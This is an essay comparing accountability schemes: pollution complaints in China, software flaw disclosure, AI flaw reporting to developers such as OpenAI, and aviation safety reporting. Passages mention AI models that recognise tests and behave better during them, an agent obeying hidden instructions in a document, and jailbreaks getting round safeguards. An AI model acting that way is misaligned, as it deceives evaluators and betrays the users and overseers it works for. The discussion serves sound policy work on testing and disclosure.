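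Regulators with limited staff might have punished the companies named in complaints and neglected the rest. To test this, the researchers included 95% of companies in some cities and 70% in others. Companies that received no complaints did not pollute noticeably more in the cities with more complaints. Outdoor sulphur dioxide levels were about 3.5% lower in those cities, although the statistical evidence is weak.

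### Whose position the complaints strengthened

The companies lost the savings they had made by switching off their equipment. Local officials lost some of their freedom to overlook violations by important employers, and those who responded well may have improved their chances of promotion. People living near the factories got cleaner air.

The central government probably gained most. It wanted cities to enforce its pollution limits, and volunteers helped with this at almost no cost. It had invited complaints by opening a national hotline in 2006 and, from 2014, requiring city environmental bureaus to have accounts on popular social media. Each complaint that a bureau resolved also left people with one less reason to protest. The researchers did not measure public trust in the government, so the government's political gain is an inference from their results.

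In Bovens's terms, the complaints made companies more answerable to the local bureaus, and the bureaus more answerable to the higher officials who controlled promotions. No one used a complaint to ask the central government to explain anything, such as why a limit was so high or why it let local politicians interfere with regulators. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that governments without elections still face important sources of accountability. But fear of protest can constrain a government without making it explain itself to anyone.

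The same complaints could therefore improve enforcement and reduce pressure on the state for political change. This would be co-optation if the state is seen as the monitored party. But the pollution that the volunteers had complained about did fall.

### Why a ruler might want critics

An authoritarian ruler who punishes criticism soon has trouble finding out what people think, a problem political scientists call the dictator's dilemma. Dimitrov (2023) explains in *Dictatorship and Information* that citizens who fear punishment hide their discontent, so the ruler cannot tell how much to repress and how much to concede. Marquis (2023) notes in *Martin Dimitrov on ‘Dictatorship and Information’* that some leaders are also unwilling to look for this information. In 1953 the leaders of East Germany had too little warning of worker unrest that spread to nearly every province.

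A ruler also needs to know what his subordinates are doing, because local officials who take bribes will not report themselves. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argued in 2009 that a freer press helps a dictator control his officials. A ruler with plenty of oil needs this help less, because his income depends less on a well-run country, so he is more likely to suppress the press and rely on secret police. Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, accepts that reporting on local officials can help a regime govern, but adds that it can also reveal how many people are unhappy. A regime may therefore do best to allow some of this reporting and adjust the limit according to how tense society is. Lorentzen's 2009 draft, *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship*, presents an earlier version of the model.

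To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a country has 1,000 towns, each with one official. In an ordinary year 200 towns do badly, and in a bad year, about one in ten, 400 do. An official who takes bribes doubles the chance that his town does badly. The ruler cannot see the bribes, but lets newspapers report on 100 struggling towns each year before the censors step in. He then fines the officials of those 100 towns.

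An honest official has a 10% chance of appearing in a story, and a corrupt one has a 20% chance. A fine of just over 100,000 yuan will deter an official from taking bribes worth 10,000 yuan, because the extra ten percentage points of risk will cost him more than that on average. Honest officials will sometimes pay the fine through bad luck, so the ruler must raise their salaries by about 10,000 yuan to keep them. If the censors allowed only ten stories a year, the fine would have to exceed a million yuan, which would be much harder to collect. If they allowed none, honest and corrupt officials would run the same risk, so no fine would deter corruption.

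The limit also keeps people from learning how many others are unhappy. Suppose an uprising has a 10% chance of succeeding if 200 towns join and a 45% chance if 400 join, and that a struggling town will join only if the chance is above 30%. With a free press, the 400 struggling towns in a bad year would know how many they were and rise up. With censorship, they see 100 stories every year. A struggling town that the newspapers had not mentioned would put the chance of a bad year at only one in four. It would therefore put an uprising's chance of success at about 19% and stay quiet.

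This has a drawback for the ruler, because his censors also keep him from learning how bad the year is. The model also assumes that journalists report only on local matters. If they could criticise the ruler himself, the limit would not protect him.

### Limits of the theory

The theory treats the government as one actor, but local officials do much of the suppressing. The China Story's *China's Defiant Local Newspapers* recounts how the investigative newspaper *Southern Weekend* exposed an AIDS epidemic in rural Henan province in 2000. Henan's authorities threatened journalists who tried to cover it, another newspaper fired a reporter who had written about it, and two doctors who spoke out faced harassment and later went into exile. In a more recent case, China Media Project reports that police in Chengdu detained two journalists over an article accusing local officials in Sichuan of seizing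 a construction project's assets. The police released them after the case drew wide attention and online censorship.

The volunteers in the pollution experiment ran a smaller risk because they complained about companies, through channels that the government had approved. The researchers had consulted experienced environmental groups beforehand and heard of no reprisals against the volunteers. A local official can more easily accept a complaint that a factory has broken a limit than an article about his own conduct. Shao (2018), in *Dilemma of Criticism*, makes a related objection to the theory, that it does not distinguish between types of criticism, which may threaten a regime's legitimacy in different ways.

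Dimitrov doubts that rulers learn much from public criticism. He found that communist governments in Eastern Europe and China preferred internal channels, such as reports that only officials could read, and he thinks public channels serve mainly to let the government put on a show of responding to grievances. The Chinese experiment partly supports him, since the authorities already had the pollution readings and learned nothing new about emissions from the Weibo posts. But their response was more than a show, because violations fell by more than half.

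Information does not guarantee political survival, either. Bulgaria's communist leader, Todor Zhivkov, knew in the summer of 1989 that senior colleagues were plotting to remove him, but they still removed him in November.

### What carries over to AI companies

A company's leaders can also welcome criticism of what they oversee while avoiding criticism of themselves. OpenAI let outside investigators study how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack but excluded its own safeguards and decisions. It may have had other reasons for this limit, including that its internal inquiry was still running. OpenAI also faces courts, competitors, a free press and staff who can leave, so its leaders have far less control over critics than the ruler in Lorentzen's model.

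The experiment in China suggests that a public complaint can prompt a company to act even when it contains no new evidence. Similarly, an AI company that has known about a fault for months may fix it only when customers can see other people asking about it. But the companies in China mostly had to switch on equipment they already owned. An AI developer could respond just as quickly if its staff had left a monitoring tool off, but it has no similarly quick fix for a model that recognises tests and behaves better during them. Publishing a weakness in an AI agent also gives people a way to attack it, whereas publishing a company's sulphur dioxide readings carries no such risk.

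The argument against letting audited parties choose their auditors applies more easily to AI. Developers choose their own evaluators and can reward friendly ones with access, as Gujarat's factories rewarded friendly auditors with business. Assigning evaluators at random would remove that reward, although a new evaluator might need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason.

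Checking AI evaluators' work would be harder than checking the pollution auditors' work. The engineers in Gujarat measured the same chemicals at the same outlet with the same methods as the auditors, so a large difference was good evidence that someone had made up a number. But two honest evaluators can get different results from the same AI model because they asked it different questions or gave it different tools. Models that recognise tests and behave differently during them would also complicate unannounced checks. Factories could do something similar during audits, because they knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day.

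The greatest difference from AI evaluation is that Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its power, and the factories that cleaned up were the ones with the most reason to fear that it would. No American law requires AI developers to submit to a comparable audit, and no agency has a legal limit against which to judge the results. If an honest evaluator reported that a model was dangerous, the developer would have to worry about customers, investors and future laws, but no official could shut the model down the following week.

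A powerful regulator was not enough to ensure accurate audits in Gujarat, however. The factories that chose their own auditors faced the same regulator, compulsory audits and penalties as the others, but their auditors still filed false reports. If Congress required AI developers to undergo audits but let them choose and pay the auditors, it would be repeating the arrangement that failed there.

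## Flaw reports sent to software and AI developers

Polluting factories rarely welcome monitors, but many software companies invite outsiders to look for faults in their products and pay them for what they find. The outsiders normally tell the company first, because publishing a fault also shows criminals where to attack. The company therefore hears bad news in private without paying for the privacy, whereas Gujarat's factories had to buy that privacy from their auditors. Security researchers have argued for more than thirty years about how long a fault should stay private.

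### Private reports, immediate publication and deadlines

At first, people who found a flaw usually told the maker and waited for a fix. The CERT Coordination Center, which an American defence agency set up at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, passed reports to software makers and generally published nothing until a fix existed. Researchers complained that some makers left reports unaddressed for months or years because customers could not object to a fault they did not know about. In the 1990s many researchers began to post full details on Bugtraq, an email list, often without warning the maker. Customers could then switch off the faulty program, and the maker could no longer deny the problem. But attackers read the same emails before the maker had started on a repair.

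Coordinated disclosure combines private reporting with publication. In 2000 CERT announced that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after telling the developer, whether or not a fix was ready. The deadline matters because the developer pays for the repair, while its customers suffer most of the harm from an attack. If a flaw can stay secret indefinitely, the developer saves money by putting off the repair. Once a publication date is set, it may lose customers if the fix isn't ready in time.

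Google has a team, Project Zero, that looks for serious faults in widely used software, including Google's own. For over a decade, its researchers let makers choose the date when a fault was made public, an arrangement they call "coordinated". According to Google Project Zero (2019), a policy document that the team still updates, many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team now gives makers 90 days. If a maker meets the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that customers have time to install it. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes on day 90, or up to two weeks later if a fix is about to arrive. If a maker refuses to fix a fault, the team publishes that too, with its own assessment of the refusal.

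### How much publication speeds up repair

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, measured how the publication of flaws affected software vendors. They combined records of flaws from the early 2000s held by CERT and by SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. Vendors had learned of some flaws privately and of others at the same time as the public. Some of the privately reported flaws became public before there was a fix.

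The researchers used a statistical model from medical survival studies to estimate the chance that a maker would release a fix on a given day for a fault that was still open. Publishing a fault raised that chance nearly two and a half times, so a fault with a 2% chance while secret would have had about a 5% chance if public. Makers also fixed severe faults sooner, and open-source projects released fixes faster than makers that kept their code secret.

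The faults made public were not chosen at random, so the estimate depends on how well the model adjusts for differences between public and private faults. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog, replotted the data in a simple graph and found that public faults had stayed open longer than private ones. A likely explanation is that researchers reported the most dangerous faults privately and makers repaired those first. The model adjusts for severity and the graph does not, but the graph is still a reason not to treat the estimate as exact.

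Project Zero's own record is encouraging, since by July 2025 makers had met its deadline for 95.5% of 2,131 faults, and one maker had become 40% faster over seven years. These figures have no comparison group either, and a deadline from Google probably puts more pressure on a maker than one from a student. Project Zero acknowledges that some makers deal with its reports ahead of reports without a deadline, so part of its success may come from makers delaying their work on other people's reports.

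In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero names the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a fault but withholds the technical details, so anyone can now follow each case. The table below summarises the faults that the team reported in 2026 to the five makers with the most closed reports, using the list that Google Project Zero updated on 3 November. A report counts as closed when the maker fixes the fault or decides not to.

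| Maker | Reports closed | Median days to close | Closed after day 90 | Still open after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 11 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Samsung | 10 | 76 | 1 | 1 |
| Adobe | 9 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 6 | 43 | 1 | 5 |
| Linux kernel | 5 | 26 | 0 | 0 |

Google, the team's own employer, has the most overdue faults of any maker. All five are in its Pixel phones or its Android software, and in the list for 2025, three faults in a Google component called BigWave took 199 to 201 days. Phone repairs have to pass through more people than repairs to a small program, so the numbers do not show which makers are most diligent. But customers can use them to ask Google why it is late, and Google cannot answer that nobody reported the fault.

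### When a bounty buys silence

A bug bounty is a payment that a company offers to outsiders who report faults. It brings in reports that the company would otherwise miss, often for less than it would spend on finding the faults itself. The terms may forbid testers to publish without the company's permission. If they also set no deadline for repairing the fault or allowing publication, the company can pay for the report, leave the fault unrepaired and keep the tester from publishing it. Some programmes are open only to invited testers, and the public cannot see their terms.

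The worst known example is Uber's. In 2016 two hackers took data on 57 million of its riders and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bounty programme and had them sign non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated that they had taken no data. It did not tell the FTC, which was already investigating its security. A new chief executive disclosed the theft in 2017, and in 2022 a jury convicted the former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the FTC and concealing a crime. This was extortion under the name of a bounty, and ordinary programmes are nothing like it, but the concealment lasted a year because confidentiality is so normal in bounties.

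A bounty programme does not silence testers if its terms let them publish after a fix or a set date, and it does not bind testers who never accepted those terms. Project Zero applies its publication deadline to every software maker. An independent tester has more to lose by insisting on a deadline, because companies usually limit their promise not to sue to testers who follow the programme's rules. If she publishes early, she may lose both the payment and the legal protection.

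### Two faults in ChatGPT Agent

The clearest public example of quick repair in AI involves the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, which tests AI systems under voluntary agreements with developers. In July 2025 it examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a customer's behalf. Early access helped CAISI understand how the product worked, and it later tested the released version.

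According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new faults. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's protections made the faults harmless, but its further work showed that they did not. It reported the faults at once, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

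Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with OpenAI for longer, from May to August, on the safeguards that stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its product and to others by retraining its filters. The institute then tested the new version and concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Because the testers had seen internal tools that attackers could not, they also found faults that an attacker would have had trouble finding.

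OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 12 September. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, followed on 25 September with *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a short release that describes no flaws and refers readers to the companies' own posts. The public therefore knows what a government agency found in a commercial product only because the company chose to publish it. OpenAI also chose the date, the wording and the claim about how quickly it acted, and it said the work "builds accountability and trust in our systems".

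OpenAI did fix the faults, and it deserves credit for that. But in this case it was not accountable to anyone in Bovens's sense, because CAISI could not penalise it and told the public nothing that OpenAI had not already said. If OpenAI had taken six months to fix the faults, it could have left them out of its post, and readers would have had no reason to suspect an omission.

### The 2025 proposal

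Government testers with special access are rare. Most people who find a flaw in an AI system are outside researchers or customers, and in 2025 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed a system for them in a paper called *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They wanted to borrow from software security, and made three recommendations:

1. Testers should use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that a developer can reproduce the problem and judge how urgent it is.
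2. Developers should accept reports on a wide range of flaws, well beyond conventional security faults, and promise not to take legal action against testers who act in good faith.
3. A shared system should pass each report on to every developer and organisation that the flaw may affect.

The reason for the last recommendation is that a trick for getting past one company's safeguards often works on its competitors' models too. A tester who tells only one developer therefore leaves the others' customers exposed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a similar arrangement, in which a developer would subscribe to reports about its own models and a government agency would subscribe to those about cybersecurity.

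Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, describe a free online form for reporting AI flaws, which they designed after consulting 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After filling in six required fields, a tester can send one report to several developers, security agencies and public databases, or download it and send it herself. Several organisations that helped with the design have agreed to connect their own systems to the form. It does not store reports centrally, partly because a collection of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target for attackers. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

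### Channels, protection and response times in 2026

For the same paper, Longpre and colleagues examined 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents, run by developers, security agencies and databases. Nine allowed the reporter to make the flaw public, eight coordinated with other organisations, and only three accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers they spoke to did not know the developers' channels existed. The longest form had 53 fields. Most forms omitted details that developers said they needed, such as the version of the model tested.

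Many smaller companies have no channel at all. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies that sell AI products, and found that 36% gave outsiders no way to report a fault. About 40% ran a bounty programme. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and what they accepted varied with the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
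|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Getting round the model's restrictions ("jailbreaking") | 3 | 8 |
| False statements ("hallucination") | 1 | 6 |

Companies are most willing to accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security faults or threaten their own property. Some that don't pay for jailbreak reports still accept them through another channel. But when Piao and colleagues examined 320 public incidents involving these companies, most concerned harmful content. A customer whose chatbot gave dangerous advice may have the hardest time finding anyone at the company responsible for taking the report.

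Legal protection is similarly patchy. Among policies that mentioned AI, 67% contained some form of safe harbour, a promise not to take action against testers who follow the rules, compared with 18% of other policies. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. Companies can still sue, however, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research into bias and other harms in generative AI, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their platforms. A safe harbour in a bounty policy may not keep a tester's account open either, and Facebook's treatment of the New York University team showed how damaging a closed account can be.

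Public evidence on how fast developers respond comes mostly from cases that went well. Townsend reported in SecurityWeek that OpenAI heard of another fault in its agents on 4 June 2026 and had fixed it by 8 June. Aurascape, a security company, said in a press release that it reported a fault to OpenAI on 4 August 2025 and that OpenAI confirmed it the same day and repaired it within two weeks. The release also advertised Aurascape's own product. Testers whom developers ignore have less to advertise, and may have signed terms that bar them from speaking publicly. Piao and colleagues do mention one team that reported a flaw to several suppliers of commercial language software, got little response, and found that most had not repaired it.

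### Flaws that nobody can patch

Developers have a serious objection to applying the 90-day deadline to AI. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can usually rewrite it, whereas a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no one wrote by hand. Google's policy warns that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible, and OpenAI's excludes some problems because they "cannot be fixed directly". The fault in the invoice example, where an agent obeys instructions it finds in a document, may be a problem of this kind. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated tester that searches for such faults in the company's browser agent so that OpenAI can repair them before attackers find them. Fortune (2025) quoted security experts who doubted that this could solve the underlying problem. If no fix is possible, publishing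 a report at the deadline would reveal to attackers a weakness that customers still have.

Project Zero has heard a version of this complaint for years. It replies that attackers often already know of a fault, and that a published fault is usually only one of several an attacker needs, so anyone able to complete the attack could probably have found another way in. The first point also applies to AI, but the second is much weaker there, because someone with no technical skill can sometimes reuse a jailbreak by copying it.

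Better replies to flaw reports distinguish between curing a flaw and reducing the harm it can do. A developer that cannot make its agent immune to hidden instructions can still stop it from paying new suppliers without a person's approval. Anthropic and OpenAI both made flaws in their models much harder to exploit without curing them. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that British and American government testers found a way round Anthropic's safeguards so serious that the company rebuilt the whole system around the model instead of patching it. By the end of AISI's work with OpenAI, a successful attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have caught the attacker and closed the account.

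The report can also be published without the method for exploiting the flaw. Project Zero's trial publishes the maker, product and date but no technical details. A developer could do the same for an AI flaw, adding how serious it is and what customers should do. A business that uses the payment agent needs to know that it should withdraw the agent's access to the bank account, but it does not need the text that fooled the agent. For flaws that could help someone make a weapon, there is a good case for never publishing the method, even after the deadline.

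It can still be unclear when an AI flaw counts as fixed. If the agent obeyed a hidden instruction in 31 of 100 trials before the repair and in three afterwards, the developer will call the flaw fixed, but the tester may not. Organisers of a public test at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024 dealt with this by giving testers a description of what the model was meant to do, requiring statistical evidence for each flaw, and having an independent panel settle disputes, a check that is missing when an AI developer judges its own repairs.

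### Consequences, comparison and a public record

Private reports are often the quickest way to get a flaw fixed, and developers need outsiders to send them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. But a private report reaches only the developer responsible for the flaw, who can decide that it is minor without anyone else knowing. A tester who wants the developer to face consequences also has to report the flaw elsewhere, for instance to a regulator, although the laws in force in 2026 mostly require reports of events that have already done serious harm.

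Customers also cannot compare developers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects the competitors' systems. Without the number of reports, the response times and the refusals, customers cannot tell a company that repairs everything in a week from one that repairs only what a government agency finds. The more careful company may even look worse, because inviting reports gives it more flaws to admit.

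Public databases fill some of this gap. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and Sidhu and colleagues expect such collections to put outside pressure on developers to monitor their products properly. These databases depend largely on news stories and volunteers, so a flaw that a developer quietly repairs before it harms anyone will usually not appear in them, and other developers lose the chance to learn from it.

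An AI developer could remedy much of this by publishing a list like Project Zero's, with the date of each report, the product, the date of the fix and the reports the developer rejected. The list would not reveal any method of attack, but it would show every deadline the developer missed, as Project Zero's does for Google.

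## Confidential safety reports in aviation

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report hazards and near misses, including their own mistakes, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The system is run by the space agency NASA, which has no power over anyone in aviation. An airline that finds it has broken a safety rule can disclose the violation to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and can ground their aircraft. Both arrangements offer leniency in return for information, but only the second gives that information to a regulator.

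### Why pilots would not report to the regulator

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control on the approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots and, according to the pilots' association AOPA, also told the FAA, which said it did not know what to do with the information.

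The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975 and promised not to discipline most people who used it. According to AOPA, no reports arrived in the first six months. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traced distrust of the scheme to an FAA programme on near collisions that had ended a few years before. Contributors to that programme believed that the agency had manipulated or left out their data. The FAA had also withdrawn the programme's promise of immunity after about a year, and reports had dried up.

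Pilots were also wary because the FAA runs air traffic control, so many of the hazards they wanted to report came from the FAA's own work. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself, and the FAA turned to NASA, a research agency that cannot punish anyone. The main aviation organisations agreed to recommend the scheme to their members after the FAA made changes that included keeping airlines' names out of the database. ASRS opened on 15 April 1976.

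### How a report travels

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, written when he directed the system, describe the steps:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else in aviation fills in a form. The reporter's name and contact details go on a detachable strip.
2. Two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the name attached, because the promise of confidentiality does not cover these.
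3. If the report describes a hazard, they may send an alert message to an organisation that could fix it, such as an airport, a manufacturer or the FAA.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter for more detail. The staff then remove the names of people and companies, return the strip to the reporter and destroy the original.
5. The reports that analysts select for full analysis go into a database that anyone can search online.

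The returned strip can protect a pilot who has broken a rule. The FAA may not use the report itself against anyone, but it may learn of the violation another way, for instance from a controller who saw it. If the pilot can then prove that he filed a report within ten days, he will escape a fine or a suspended licence. The violation must have been accidental and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found him in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still record the new violation, so he cannot count on this protection again for five years.

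The original terms were more generous, as one report protected everyone involved in an incident, not just the person who filed it. In 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, tried to abolish this immunity, arguing that "freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another." He said the immunity had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in two years, and that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

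Bond had a point about the blank forms. But according to the chairman of the House subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, the agency had lost more than a quarter of the blocked cases only because it had not asked NASA in time whether a report existed. Only about 3% of reports concerned matters on which the FAA would have taken enforcement action. Aviation groups also suspected the agency's motives, because an ASRS study had just contradicted its figures on near collisions. Under pressure from these groups and Congress, Bond settled for the narrower protection that exists now, covering only the person who files.

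The FAA still provides most of the money for ASRS, so it funds the collection of complaints about its own controllers and procedures, much as Gujarat's factories paid for their audits. The ASRS arrangement has lasted better because the FAA does not choose the analysts and the people who supply the reports would notice if it interfered.

### What happens after an alert

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). It has issued more than 8,150 alerts. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, so any one report is unlikely to lead to an alert.

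Some alerts have led to fixes for serious hazards. One dark night in the 1970s, a controller at Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet and gave him a heading. The pilot grew worried about the mountains and had to ask at least three times before the controller told him that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. His report was the second of this kind. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas.

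Recipients don't have to act on an alert or reply to it. Connell's *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2016) reports 939 responses to the 2,212 alerts issued from 2006 to 2015, or 42%. The early summary *NASA aviation safety reporting system* records responses to 108 of the first 130 alerts, or 83%, so recipients were much more likely to reply when the scheme was new. The replies from 2006 to 2015 break down as follows.

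| What the recipient replied | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Had acted because of the alert | 21% |
| Had begun to act because of the alert | 11% |
| Had begun to act before the alert arrived | 15% |
| Disputed the facts | 22% |
| Had too little information to act | 12% |
| Other, such as seeing no problem or still investigating | 19% |

Recipients reported about one action for every seven alerts, though some may have acted without replying. The large share of disputes results partly from confidentiality. ASRS analysts can phone the reporter but, according to Reynard, are not allowed to contact anyone else to check the account.

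On 22 March 2026 an Air Canada plane hit a fire truck that a controller had cleared to cross a runway at LaGuardia Airport in New York. The plane's two pilots died. Ellis and Hicken (2026), in *Please do something*, searched the ASRS database for CNN and found at least a dozen reports of hazards at the airport in the previous two years. In July 2024 a copilot had reported that controllers cleared his plane to cross a runway while another plane was landing, then stopped his plane just in time. The title quotes a pilot who wrote the summer before the crash that controllers were "pushing the line".

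The journalists could find these warnings only because ASRS publishes its reports, and anyone at the FAA could have found them too. But a dozen reports in two years are hard to interpret. Pilots report near misses all over the country, regulators had not necessarily verified these accounts, and no one can tell whether acting on them would have prevented the crash.

### What confidentiality costs

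The LaGuardia reports named an airport, but they could not have named an airline because ASRS removes companies' names before publication. If forty mechanics at one airline reported pressure to sign off unfinished repairs, a reader of the database would learn only that this happens somewhere in the industry. The airline would lose no customers, and neither NASA nor the public could ask it to explain itself. As Connell told the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, "we stay away from enforcement or corrective action or follow-up".

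ASRS also cannot show how common a fault is. In *ASRS*, a paper making the case for schemes of this kind, NASA concedes that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, although people sometimes treat them as one. Controllers had filed 44.5% of the reports in 1979 but filed 3% in February 2026. The drop reflects a change in who sends reports to NASA much more than a change in what controllers see. Similarly, reports about one airport could rise because it has become more dangerous, because it has more flights, or because a safety officer reminds colleagues to file.

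These losses are reasonable for a scheme meant to collect explanations. More than 70% of the first 297,000 reports revealed human error, often the reporter's own. Accident investigators seldom get this information, because the people who made the mistake may be dead or afraid of a lawsuit. Airlines now run similar programmes for their own staff, and most share their reports with ASRS. According to NASA's paper, a company that keeps reports in-house may be tempted to suppress anything that makes it look bad.

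### Southwest confesses, and keeps flying

The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program lets companies such as airlines avoid a penalty by reporting violations they discover in their own operations, provided they stop the violation and fix its cause. Reports name the company and go to the FAA, which can ground aircraft. On paper, the program therefore keeps both the reporter's identity and the enforcement power that ASRS gives up.

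In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large piece of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA responded with mandatory inspections for cracks in older 737s. Southwest Airlines discovered on 14 March 2007 that it had missed these inspections on 46 aircraft, and the next day it told the FAA inspector who supervised its maintenance. The rules required the airline to ground the aircraft and the FAA to make sure it did. The inspector instead encouraged Southwest to make a formal disclosure, which the FAA accepted on 19 March.

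The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) reports that Southwest said in its formal disclosure that it was complying again, but kept flying aircraft that were overdue for inspection. In the eight days after Southwest first told the FAA, these aircraft made 1,451 flights with an estimated 145,000 passengers. Several landed more than once at airports where Southwest could have inspected them. When Southwest did inspect the aircraft, it found cracks in five. About six million people had flown on the overdue aircraft over as much as nine months.

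According to Southwest officials and two FAA inspectors who worked on the airline, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, the supervisor had known that the aircraft were still flying. He could accept and close a disclosure by himself, so his manager did not learn how serious this one was. The man who managed Southwest's disclosures and dealt with the FAA was a former FAA inspector who had reported to the same supervisor. He had moved from the agency to the airline in two weeks.

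One of the two inspectors had raised concerns about Southwest's compliance in 2003 and began urging a full review in 2006. After he complained about the missed inspections, the FAA received an anonymous, vague complaint about him, which the supervisor reportedly said had come from Southwest. Nobody substantiated it, but the FAA took him off oversight duties for five months while it investigated. By April 2007 the FAA's internal reviews had found the supervisor complicit, but the agency only moved him to another office and did not begin enforcement against the airline until November.

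### The penalty and the reforms

Southwest's admission had protected it from any penalty until Boutris and Peters, who both worked for the FAA, went to Congress. The chairman of the House transportation committee took up the case in early 2008, and the FAA then proposed to fine the airline more than $10 million. The two men testified in April, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in March 2009.

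The Inspector General blamed an "overly collaborative relationship" between the FAA's local office and Southwest. The airline had broken four safety directives eight times since December 2006, and the FAA had kept accepting its disclosures without checking that the airline had fixed the cause. The agency had not reviewed Southwest's system for complying with directives since 1999. Its customer service policy, in place since 2003, treated the companies it regulated as its customers, rather than their passengers.

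The FAA fully accepted six of the Inspector General's eight recommendations. Managers now had to approve each disclosure and confirm the repair before closing it. A rule that took effect in 2011 barred former inspectors for two years from representing an airline they had overseen in its dealings with the FAA. The agency refused to rotate supervisors between airlines, since moving them and their families would cost at least $12 million a year. It also resisted creating an independent office to investigate its employees' safety complaints, and offered another internal reporting channel instead. The Inspector General called that response unacceptable, and in 2012 Congress required such an office.

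The FAA and Southwest remained too close after these reforms. AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines* reports that the Department of Transportation later upheld new whistleblower complaints about the office that oversaw the airline. Inspectors had found dealing with Southwest intimidating, the airline had not properly certified 88 second-hand 737s from abroad, and senior FAA leaders had interfered with the office's work between 2018 and 2020. Adding a manager's signature does little if managers are also reluctant to confront the airline.

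### Whether NASA would have done better

Suppose a Southwest mechanic had reported the missed inspections to NASA in March 2007. The analysts could have bypassed the supervisor by sending an alert to FAA headquarters, which receives all such alerts. But they would have removed the airline's name, so headquarters would have learned that someone was flying 737s without checking for cracks and would have had to ask every airline that owned old 737s. The aircraft would have kept flying in the meantime, although the supervisor could have grounded them with one telephone call.

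NASA's independence thus helps it hear about mistakes, but another body has to act on them. The FAA could act, but its closeness to Southwest stopped it. Governments will face the same choice of who should receive reports if they adopt the reporting system for harm caused by AI that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends.

The two schemes also protect different parties, which complicates the comparison. ASRS protects an individual who has made a mistake and has little to gain from repeating it. The disclosure programme protected a company that saved money for as long as its aircraft stayed in service, so it should have had the stricter limit on repeat offenders. Yet a pilot loses protection for five years after one violation, while the FAA kept accepting disclosures from Southwest.

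### The European answer

The European Union has tried to get both benefits from a single receiver of reports. Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, engineers and others to report certain events that may pose a significant risk. They normally report to their employer within 72 hours, and the employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national aviation authority. Employers and authorities must also accept voluntary reports of anything else. The authority knows which company a report is about and can ground aircraft.

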